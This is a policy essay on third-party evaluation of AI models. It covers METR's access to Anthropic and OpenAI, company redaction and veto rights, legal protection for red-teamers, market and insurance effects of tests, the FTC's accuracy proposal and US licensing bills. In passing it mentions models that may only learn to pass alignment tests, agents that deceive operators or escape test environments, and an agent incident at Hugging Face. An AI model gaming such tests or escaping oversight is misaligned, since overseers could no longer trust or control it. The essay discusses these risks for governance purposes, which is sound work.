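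SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR fails on independence, staffing and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges writes that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. The essay responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and cited the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

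The point about authority is hard to answer. The charge of dependence is weaker than it looks, because METR published an unflattering opinion of Anthropic's report a month later, when Anthropic had the power to block it. That doesn't prove METR will always publish unflattering opinions, and a reader can't see which criticisms the authors left out.

Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that make it harder to seek out a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modeled on the board that inspects the auditors of US public companies. The FRONTIER Act would write access and conflict-of-interest rules into law.

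Third-party testing needs enough qualified people. In October 2026, Anthropic said it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). METR says it has piloted risk assessments with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A team of six at each would take 30 people, and rechecking their work would take more.

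The shortage of qualified assessors makes the Gujarat reforms hard to copy. Random assignment protects against favoritism only if there are several capable assessors to choose from, and people with the right skills can often earn more at the companies they would assess. Goyal and colleagues say this leaves a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of more independent auditors who see less. The two could be combined, with outsiders testing every public product and small embedded teams examining unreleased models and company records.

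### Who decides what gets published

METR's 2026 assessments show how different the terms can be, even for one assessor.

| Assessment | What METR could see | The company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the scope and terms of the work | Some figures and many direct quotations from the agents' reasoning |
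| Anthropic on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole review | Nothing |
| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, November | The internal risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say that it had | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most power over the October review and removed nothing. A right of veto can still distort the public record, even if nobody falsifies a sentence, because readers see only the reviews that a company allows. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, three of them unfavorable, and companies block two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, of which seven (88%) are favorable, although the true share is 70%.

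A right to redact affects the conclusion less but can leave readers unable to see the evidence for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but a company protecting a commercial lead would also say it. METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where they are taking its word.

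The missing evidence matters because another expert who saw it might weigh it differently. METR writes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. In the companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

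Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues against relying too much on private audits. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that others have debated for decades, but nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can work out what a good standard would be. As one of the three Hugging Face investigators, Cotra had seen firsthand how much a developer can leave out.

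The case for confidentiality is stronger for evidence that could help attackers or competitors, such as a working jailbreak or the details of a training method. The number of incidents that a monitoring system missed usually wouldn't help them, although it might embarrass the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company's board and sometimes a regulator get the full report while the public gets a summary. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

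The investigators' private version of the Hugging Face report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased others. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on the draft. OpenAI wrote its own account of the incident, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

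A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US plane crashes, and wanted legislation if companies won't agree. Wijk and colleagues thought OpenAI had set an excellent precedent by inviting outsiders in early and had been generous with its data. But the law did not require OpenAI to let them in, and Goyal and colleagues note that the incident did not even trigger California's reporting requirement for AI developers.

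Anthropic has since given up some control. According to 春夏冬, it cannot veto the risk analysis by the six METR staff it lets inside the company. But the November assessment shows how much a right to redact can still remove.

### Testing without permission

Assessors who don't ask for access don't have to accept the developer's terms. Anyone can open an account, test the public product and publish the results. But an honest red team sends many of the same requests as an attacker, and the developer may respond by closing the team's account. OpenAI switched off account bans for UK AISI, but a university researcher with an ordinary subscription doesn't have that protection.

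The researcher may also face legal trouble. Most developers' terms of service restrict attempts to get around safeguards, and a company might sue for breach of contract or under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether "security research" in the policy includes testing a chatbot for racial bias or invented court cases. In 2024, the Library of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from a copyright law that forbids breaking digital locks.

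*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a safe harbor, which protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing what they find, and to stop closing their accounts. The promise about accounts may matter more in practice, since losing an account can quickly end a project.

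If developers decide who counts as a good-faith researcher, they can exclude their critics. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let universities or other independent bodies approve researchers instead. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection to depend on following established best practices, and they warn against leaving nobody liable for real harm. Strict conditions would keep out criminals posing as academics, but they might also exclude an amateur who finds a serious flaw by accident.

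Even a generous safe harbor would protect only the testing of products that outsiders can already access. In July 2026, it would have let a researcher test ChatGPT without fear of a lawsuit, but the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was available only inside OpenAI.

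## How test results reach buyers, insurers and courts

A published test result improves a product only if customers, insurers or courts act on it. Other industries have tried this for decades, with mixed results. In AI, a few tests have led to a penalty or a repair, but there is very little data on how they affect sales.

### When buyers can't see quality

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose half the medical chatbots on sale are carefully tested and worth $100 a month to a clinic, while the others are worth $40. A clinic that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $70. If the careful developer has costs of $80, it has to cut back on testing or leave the market. Clinics then learn to expect the worse product and pay $40 for it. A sale at $90 would have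 benefited both the clinic and the careful developer, but the clinic had no reason to believe it was getting the better chatbot.

In Akerlof's own used-car example, nobody trades. Only the sellers know what each car is worth. The cars' values to their owners are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer. At any price *p* up to 2, owners offer only the cars worth less than *p* to them, which are worth *p*/2 on average. A buyer values those cars at an average of 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p*, which is less than the price. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the owners of the best remaining cars then withdraw them.

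Verified test results could reverse this process. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that the seller of the best product gains by revealing its quality. Buyers then think less of every seller who stays silent, so the second-best seller gains by revealing too, and so on down to the worst. Real buyers are less suspicious. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressing sales in New York supermarkets before and after a federal law required nutrition labels. Most low-fat dressings already had labels, but most of the fattiest did not, and the fattiest lost sales once they had to carry one. Shoppers had therefore not been assuming the worst about unlabeled dressings. A developer that leaves bad scores out of a product launch may benefit in the same way.

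Published tests can correct the market failure Akerlof described only if buyers believe and understand the results. Buyers also need results from the same test for competing products while those products are still on sale, and they need to be able to switch.

### Restaurants, heart surgeons and cars

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a letter grade for hygiene to post in the window. Cities in the county adopted the rule at different times, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie used those differences to compare restaurants before and after the change. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), they found that inspection scores rose and customers began to respond to them. Revenue rose 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell 1% at those with a C. They also reported a 20% drop in hospital admissions for foodborne illness.

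Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) rechecked that last result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* and found that it did not hold. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began. Illness would have fallen afterwards anyway, and it fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. Some of the rise in scores may also come from lenient inspectors, since many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest A. There is therefore better evidence that posted grades affect customers than that they prevent illness.

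AI buyers rarely get test results in a form as convenient as the restaurant window card. The county made every grade comparable, and diners saw it while choosing where to eat, often with another restaurant a few doors away. A chatbot's sign-up page has no such card, and a company that has built its software around one model can't switch as easily as a diner can.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on heart surgery, which listed death rates for bypass operations, adjusted for how sick the patients were. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues compared elderly heart patients in those two states with patients elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They found that surgeons in the two states shifted toward healthier patients, and that patients and hospitals were better matched, but costs rose and health outcomes got worse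 overall, especially for the sickest patients.

Suppose a hospital operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. Its expected death rate is 2.8%. If it turns away ten of the sicker patients, the expected rate falls to 2.0%, even though the quality of surgery hasn't changed. Statistical adjustment is supposed to correct for this, but surgeons can see signs of risk that the records leave out.

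A language model can also avoid hard cases by declining to answer. If the assessor leaves refusals out of the score, as the EBU and BBC did in their news test, the model looks more accurate. Apart from refusals, AI assessors have an advantage over the two states because they can give every model the same tasks, while the states have to compare hospitals that treat different patients.

Crash tests are the most encouraging case. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a private body funded by American car insurers, introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars performed acceptably. Although no law required it, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016, according to the institute, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned the top rating.

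But the institute had tested only the driver's side. When it crashed seven top-rated small SUVs on the passenger's side, only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened the side they expected the institute to test. The institute responded by adding a passenger-side rating.

AI assessors can copy much of this. IIHS buys its own cars from dealers, and an AI assessor can likewise open an ordinary account. IIHS also adds a new test when manufacturers have adapted to the old one. Its ratings have been shown to predict deaths. In a 2011 IIHS study, drivers of cars with the top rating for side crashes were 70% less likely to die in a driver-side crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating, after adjusting for driver age and sex and vehicle type and weight. AI benchmarks have no comparable record of predicting harm. A car also stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas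 a developer can replace a model overnight, which allows faults to be fixed faster but also means that test results go out of date sooner.

### Consumers and their ratings

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices, has long held that markets limit deception when a product is cheap, bought often and easy to judge. Sayyed (2026), a former FTC official, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that many AI services fit this description because people use them repeatedly and can compare them side by side or look up benchmark scores. He concedes that some answers are harder to evaluate than others. This is a large concession because the FTC cites a figure that consumers accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, and consumers who never check can't penalize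 a service for its mistakes.

Users react to faults they can notice, but their pressure can make a model more pleasant without making it more accurate. In 2025, complaints about an update to GPT-4o spread online within days, without any published test score, and OpenAI reworked the model after deciding it was "overly flattering or agreeable". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the change as an example of a developer trying to serve its customers. But when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users asked for the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers.

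There is less evidence that published accuracy tests have an effect. The BBC's second test of news assistants found fewer significant problems than its first, but the developers released better models in between, and there is no evidence that the BBC's criticism caused the improvement. A convincing study would track how many users each assistant gained or lost after the results were published, as Jin and Leslie tracked restaurant revenue.

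### Company and government purchasing

Large buyers can test models themselves, but they also look at public scores. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that companies use outside benchmarks as a first filter and then run their own trials. The firm is an investor in Arena, which ranks models, so it gains when buyers take rankings seriously. Still, a low score could keep a model off the shortlist before anyone at the company has tried it.

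Few companies switch model suppliers in a given year. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025. Over the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Some of those that stayed may have been satisfied. But if only one customer in nine switches each year, a bad test result will cost the developer little revenue within a year unless it also puts off new customers.

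Governments can also attach conditions to what they buy. Executive Order 14319, from July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". A supplier can comply by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. The order doesn't require a score on any accuracy test.

The case of DeepSeek shows how hard it is to tell whether a test changed a buyer's decision. In January 2025, the US Navy and NASA told staff not to use DeepSeek, mainly because of security and privacy concerns about a Chinese service. CAISI published its critical evaluation that September, which was too late to affect those decisions but may have discouraged other buyers.

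### Certification marks

With a certification mark, buyers don't have to read the test. The assessor sets a standard, checks the applicant against it and licenses the use of the mark, which it should withdraw if the product gets worse.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certificate covers how a company identifies risks, assigns responsibility and reviews its own work. Certification doesn't require a minimum score for accuracy or resistance to attack, so two certified developers could sell models of very different quality. A corporate buyer may still ask for the certificate because it makes a purchase easier to defend to the buyer's auditors.

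Certification marks can even attract untrustworthy sellers. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without the seal, based on ratings from an independent service that checked for spam and malicious software. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were too loose to exclude them. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised.

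A certifier of AI models would face the same temptation if it charged applicants and needed their renewals. Models would also need to be rechecked more often than privacy policies, since a new version could make the certificate wrong.

### Insurance

An insurer with a good test could charge less to cover a safer model. To set the premium, it would estimate how often the model will cause a loss and how much each loss will cost, multiply the two, and add its expenses and profit. A developer or business customer would then see the value of better testing in its premium.

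In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy that could pay for losses when an AI model's performance declines. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose rate of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Armilla assesses the model before offering cover. The AI Underwriting Company has linked insurance to its own standard, AIUC-1, and in early 2026 the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced cover for its agents based on that standard. Passing a test therefore helped a company get insurance, but neither example shows that a better score leads to a lower premium.

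Insurers need claims data to set such discounts. Suppose 1,000 customers using a high-scoring model make 10 claims in a year, and 1,000 using a low-scoring one make 20. The standard error of the difference is √(10 + 20) ≈ 5.5 claims, so the gap of 10 is only 1.8 times its standard error. A second year of data would help, but the developers would probably have replaced both models by then. Car insurers could wait for the data because cars stay on the road for years.

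Many insurers have chosen to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that uses such an exclusion has no reason to find out which model is safest. The business it insures still has a reason to choose its model carefully, since it will pay for the model's mistakes itself.

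### Warranties

A buyer can also write the test into the contract. The developer promises a minimum score on agreed questions, an assessor repeats the test every few months, and the developer refunds part of the fee if the score is too low.

The required score has to allow for chance. If a model is right 95% of the time and the test has 500 questions, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/500) ≈ 0.01, or 1 percentage point. With a required score of 95%, the model would fail nearly half the tests even though it was as good as promised. With a required score of 93%, it would fail about 2% of them, and a model whose accuracy had dropped to 90% would still almost always fail. The buyer has to keep the questions secret or replace them, for the same reasons that apply to public benchmarks.

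Ordinary customers don't get these promises. The Cato Institute notes that AI companies warn users about false answers and include disclaimers in their terms of service. Whoever resells the output may have to pay for errors. In October 2025, the Associated Press reported that Deloitte Australia would refund part of a A$440,000 government contract because its report, produced partly with GPT-4o, contained invented references. A University of Sydney researcher had spotted the errors. This outside check led to a refund, which Deloitte paid rather than the model's developer.

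### Lawsuits over false claims

Tests have had their clearest effect in court and in government enforcement. The law requires companies to have evidence for the figures they advertise, and these cases arise when someone measures a different figure.

Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a tool meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general writing, little better than chance if half the texts are by AI. The FTC's final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. In September 2024 DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. Enforcement can also affect existing purchases. A 2024 settlement with Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, let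 some schools cancel their contracts.

A claim of a very low error rate is hard to support. Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarizes hospital patients' records, had advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. Texas challenged the claim, and the company settled in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Under the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, supporting the claim with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error, with an expert checking each one.

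However, US law doesn't hold companies liable for "puffery", meaning boasts that nobody could prove false. Sayyed puts slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" in this category. A developer worried about lawsuits can remove the 98% figure from its website and call the product "brilliant" instead, which tells buyers less. An assessor's published score avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's willingness to make a claim.

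An injured person can use a test result as evidence that a developer knew about a fault, but would still have to show that the fault caused the injury. A developer that expects plaintiffs to use its test reports in court may commission fewer of them, which is one reason some bills offer legal protection in return for outside assessment.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

The FTC's cases against Workado and DoNotPay concerned the companies' claims about their products. In July 2026 the commission proposed a policy under which it would examine how developers design their products. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to request public comment, following an order from President Trump to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

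*FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains the commission's argument. The commission argues that AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows, and that customers reasonably believe them. A company that secretly steers answers toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving its customers. It can avoid liability by disclosing the goal prominently, but a line in the terms of service isn't enough. False answers caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception, although misstating how often they occur might.

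That last point fits the older cases and would suit third-party testing well, because an assessor can measure a model's error rate and compare it with the advertised one. Steering is much harder to test for. Test questions might show that a model's errors lean in one direction, but the FTC would also have to show that the developer intended this, which would probably require training records or testimony from staff.

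Like the FTC, the Cato Institute dislikes the state laws, but it says the commission's approach would make it an "arbiter of truth". Cato notes that the precedents the FTC cites involved measurable deceptions, such as hidden fees or health benefits without scientific support, while the FTC now wants to apply them to phrases like "truth-seeking AI companion". Cato asks whether the commission could also have sued Fox News over its old motto, "Fair & Balanced". It would prefer that the government teach people to evaluate AI answers for themselves.

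Cato also warns that the policy could punish safety measures. When Anthropic re-released Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards, it sent some sensitive questions to less capable models, so users got worse answers than they had asked for. The draft's exemption for cybersecurity limits weakens this example, but Sayyed points out that nothing in deception law explains the exemption. Hidden safety rules and hidden political rules both move the answer away from what the user wanted, and the FTC would need evidence that customers expect the safety rules but not the political ones.

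Three nonprofits, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), want the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that it violates the First Amendment because choices about what a model says are protected editorial judgments. They compare it to a rule requiring newspapers either to convince the government that they put accuracy first or to print a prominent disclaimer. They support the FTC's earlier cases, in which the remedy for a false claim was to stop making it.

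The three groups also say that individual facts in an answer can be right or wrong, but that accuracy has no clear meaning for a language model's behavior as a whole. They are right that no single number covers everything a model does, since the score depends on the choice of questions. But if a developer advertises 98% accuracy on a stated kind of question, an assessor can check that claim. The groups accept benchmarks as support for such voluntary claims. They think current benchmarks are too flawed for a law requiring every developer to publish its scores, and suggest that mandatory disclosure of system prompts would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge.

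The FTC can police claims about accuracy without deciding what is accurate in general. It can identify what the company promised, have someone run the relevant test, and compare the result with the promise. Sayyed proposes a similar limit. The FTC would act on facts it can verify, such as whether a system consulted the sources it was supposed to, but would not judge the quality of advice about a marriage. This approach wouldn't cover a developer that promises nothing specific and quietly slants its answers. The draft policy would cover that developer, but only by letting officials decide which slants customers would object to.

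The statement would also affect state law. The FTC argues that federal law preempts, or overrides, any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers, and gives Colorado's AI law as an example. That law could make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers, and the FTC fears that the companies would alter their models' answers to avoid liability. Sayyed replies that a company could obey the Colorado law without deceiving its customers by telling them what it had changed.

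The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) ended on July 31, and at the end of August the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would not bind anyone by itself, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC would still have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court that the company had misled its customers.

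## Licensing proposals: approval before release

The FTC can act against a company only after the company has misled its customers. Under licensing, the government decides whether to approve a model before its release. Several proposals look like licensing but are weaker, including one that would let a developer sell a model that had failed every test.

### The parts of a licensing regime

A licensing law has to specify who needs a license, what an applicant must show, who decides, and by what deadline. It also has to specify what happens if the agency misses that deadline, the penalty for releasing a model without a license, and where a rejected applicant can appeal.

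When evidence is weak, as METR found Anthropic's evidence on misalignment to be, a licensing decision can depend on whether the developer must prove that its model is safe or the government must prove that it is dangerous. An official who read METR's October review should refuse Anthropic a license under the first rule but allow the release under the second.

Deadlines involve a similar choice, between long delays and unfinished evaluations. Suppose an agency can evaluate 12 models a year and developers submit 20. Without a deadline, the backlog grows by eight models a year. After two years, 16 models are waiting, and the next applicant can expect a delay of 16 months, by which time its model will be out of date. If the law instead approves a model automatically when the agency misses its deadline, no backlog builds up, but eight of the 20 models go on sale each year without a finished evaluation.

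The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools.

A true licensing law makes it illegal to release a model until an official approves it. A weaker law lets developers release models unless an official objects. A still weaker law requires testing but gives nobody the power to stop a release because of the results.

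### Four plans from the Senate

Blumenthal and Hawley published their one-page *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* in September 2023. Two years later they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938).

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the terms, which Reuters learned from Senate aides and others close to the talks. The senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

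Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a six-point AI safety framework in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

| | Blumenthal-Hawley framework, 2023 | S. 2938, 2025 | Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft, 2026 | Cantwell framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, and of models for high-risk uses such as face recognition | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of frontier models |
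| What they must show | That they manage risks, test before release, control their data and report incidents | That they take part in government testing and hand over what it requires | That they design products to prevent catastrophic risks | That they meet federal standards |
| Who decides | A new independent oversight body | The Energy Department runs the tests, but nobody approves the model | The government, with details under negotiation | Undecided; NIST would write the standards |
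| Deadline, and what happens if the agency is late | Not stated | Not stated | Not public | Not stated |
| Penalty | Action by the oversight body, and private lawsuits | At least $1 million a day | Not public | Undecided; could be civil or criminal |
| Appeal | Not stated | Not stated | Federal court | Not stated |
| Type of rule | License | Testing duty | Power to refuse | Testing duty, so far |
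| Status in December 2026 | Outline only | In the Senate Commerce Committee | Talks at a standstill when last reported | Outline only |

Only S. 2938 has published legislative text, and none of the four proposals has a public deadline for approval decisions. A developer would want to know the deadline before almost anything else, because a delay of a few months can make it lose the lead.

The 2023 framework is the only true license of the four. The license would depend mainly on the company's procedures, as the ISO certificate does, but the oversight body could audit applicants to check whether those procedures existed in practice.

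It is also the only one of the four to require a license for ordinary high-risk uses. The Senate draft is about catastrophes, and Cantwell's testing rules mainly are too, although the framework has a separate section on AI in "consequential decisions". Either plan's safety tests would do little to help a hospital worried about a model inventing drug interactions.

### What S. 2938 would and would not stop

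S. 2938 would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced AI system unless its developer takes part in an Energy Department testing program and, on request, provides its code, training data, model weights and details of how the developer trained it. That is more access than METR or UK AISI has usually had. In the program, red teams as skilled as sophisticated criminals would attack the models, and the program would arrange independent assessments where feasible.

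The bill sets no passing score, so a developer that cooperated with testing could still sell a model that failed every test. The text is unclear about whether taking part includes waiting for the results. If developers must wait, a slow Energy Department could hold up a safe model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it, and the bill provides no appeal. If they don't have to wait, they could release a model the same day they hand over its weights.

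The minimum fine of $1 million a day would cost a company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion 1% of its sales, but it could bankrupt a startup within weeks. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could fine the larger company much more.

The ban applies when a developer gives people outside the company access to a model, including by putting it online for anyone to download. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the ban would not have covered it. The duty to take part in testing begins earlier, when a developer takes steps to start training. Government testers might therefore have examined the prototype, but the bill gives them no power to order changes.

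Buyers would learn little from the program, because the testing would be classified and the formal report would go to the developer. The bill is more useful as preparation for a later law. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements, and update it every year. The program would also develop options for controlling artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

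Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). That week, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that there was no timetable for a vote.

### The stalled draft and Cantwell's outline

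The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A developer could apparently release a model without a license or other prior approval, but the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. A developer that expected its model to be blocked would probably still ask the government informally before launch.

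The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models, while Cruz has said he wants a role for "independent judges". The draft would also override state AI laws.

Cruz and Klobuchar said on September 29 that the talks had reached a standstill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until the session after the November election. Roll Call reported on October 7 that Thune was still working on a bill.

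Cantwell took no part in those negotiations. Under the October framework, NIST would write standards for frontier models, the government and outside assessors would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check whether developers met the standards. A committee aide suggested that national security experts test whether models help with biological or nuclear weapons, while outside assessors could test whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. This division would be sensible because few outside assessors hold the clearances that weapons testing requires.

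But the framework doesn't say what happens when a model fails. The aide said enforcement would have to be worked out in discussions as the committee turned the outline into one or more bills. Cantwell's plan could soon matter more than the others. Democrats take control of both houses in January, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), and that would put her in line to return as committee chair.

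S. 2938 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Any bill also needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects the veto threat to favor a light-touch law. In September, Thune told reporters that guardrails for frontier models made sense, while Trump saw no need for them (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*).

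### The case for approval before release

Licensing makes the most sense for catastrophic harms, which market pressure does little to prevent and which nobody can undo. Once a developer lets people download a dangerous model, it can't recall the copies, so even a correct warning from an assessor the next day would come too late.

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with technical testing, audits and government power to block or reverse a release.

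Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written too early can miss the real dangers. For that reason, Anthropic had previously supported only transparency laws. He says the evidence changed when the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and he thinks biological risks may follow soon. His argument requires only that regulators can recognize four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three.

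Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. The following month, Brookings published *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), which proposed a license based on outside audits.

| | Beier and MacCarthy | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who provides a frontier model to the public | Developers of models that take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
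| What they must show | An audit against standards from a neutral body such as NIST | Published test results and risk reports, and an independent evaluation |
| Who decides | A designated government body, using approved auditors | An agency, or a court at the agency's request |
| Deadline, and what happens if the agency is late | A set period, after which approval is automatic | None, because release needs no approval |
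| Penalty | Serious civil and criminal penalties | Fines that rise with global revenue, or a ban on further releases |
| Appeal | Not stated | Fast-track court review |

Beier and MacCarthy's plan is a true license. They borrow its deadline from antitrust law, under which companies report a large merger and may complete it if officials don't act within a waiting period, usually 30 days. An agency with too few staff would approve many models by default because it ran out of time. But an outside auditor would still have checked them, unlike the eight unevaluated models in the earlier example.

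Anthropic's framework is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, but the framework would not require an outside evaluator to finish a review before each release. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and the evaluator would publish a review of the latest one, so a new model could be on sale for months before a review covering it was published.

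The agency could act if required reports were missing or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked time or access. It could also act if the developer's own assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then seek fines or stop the developer from releasing further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

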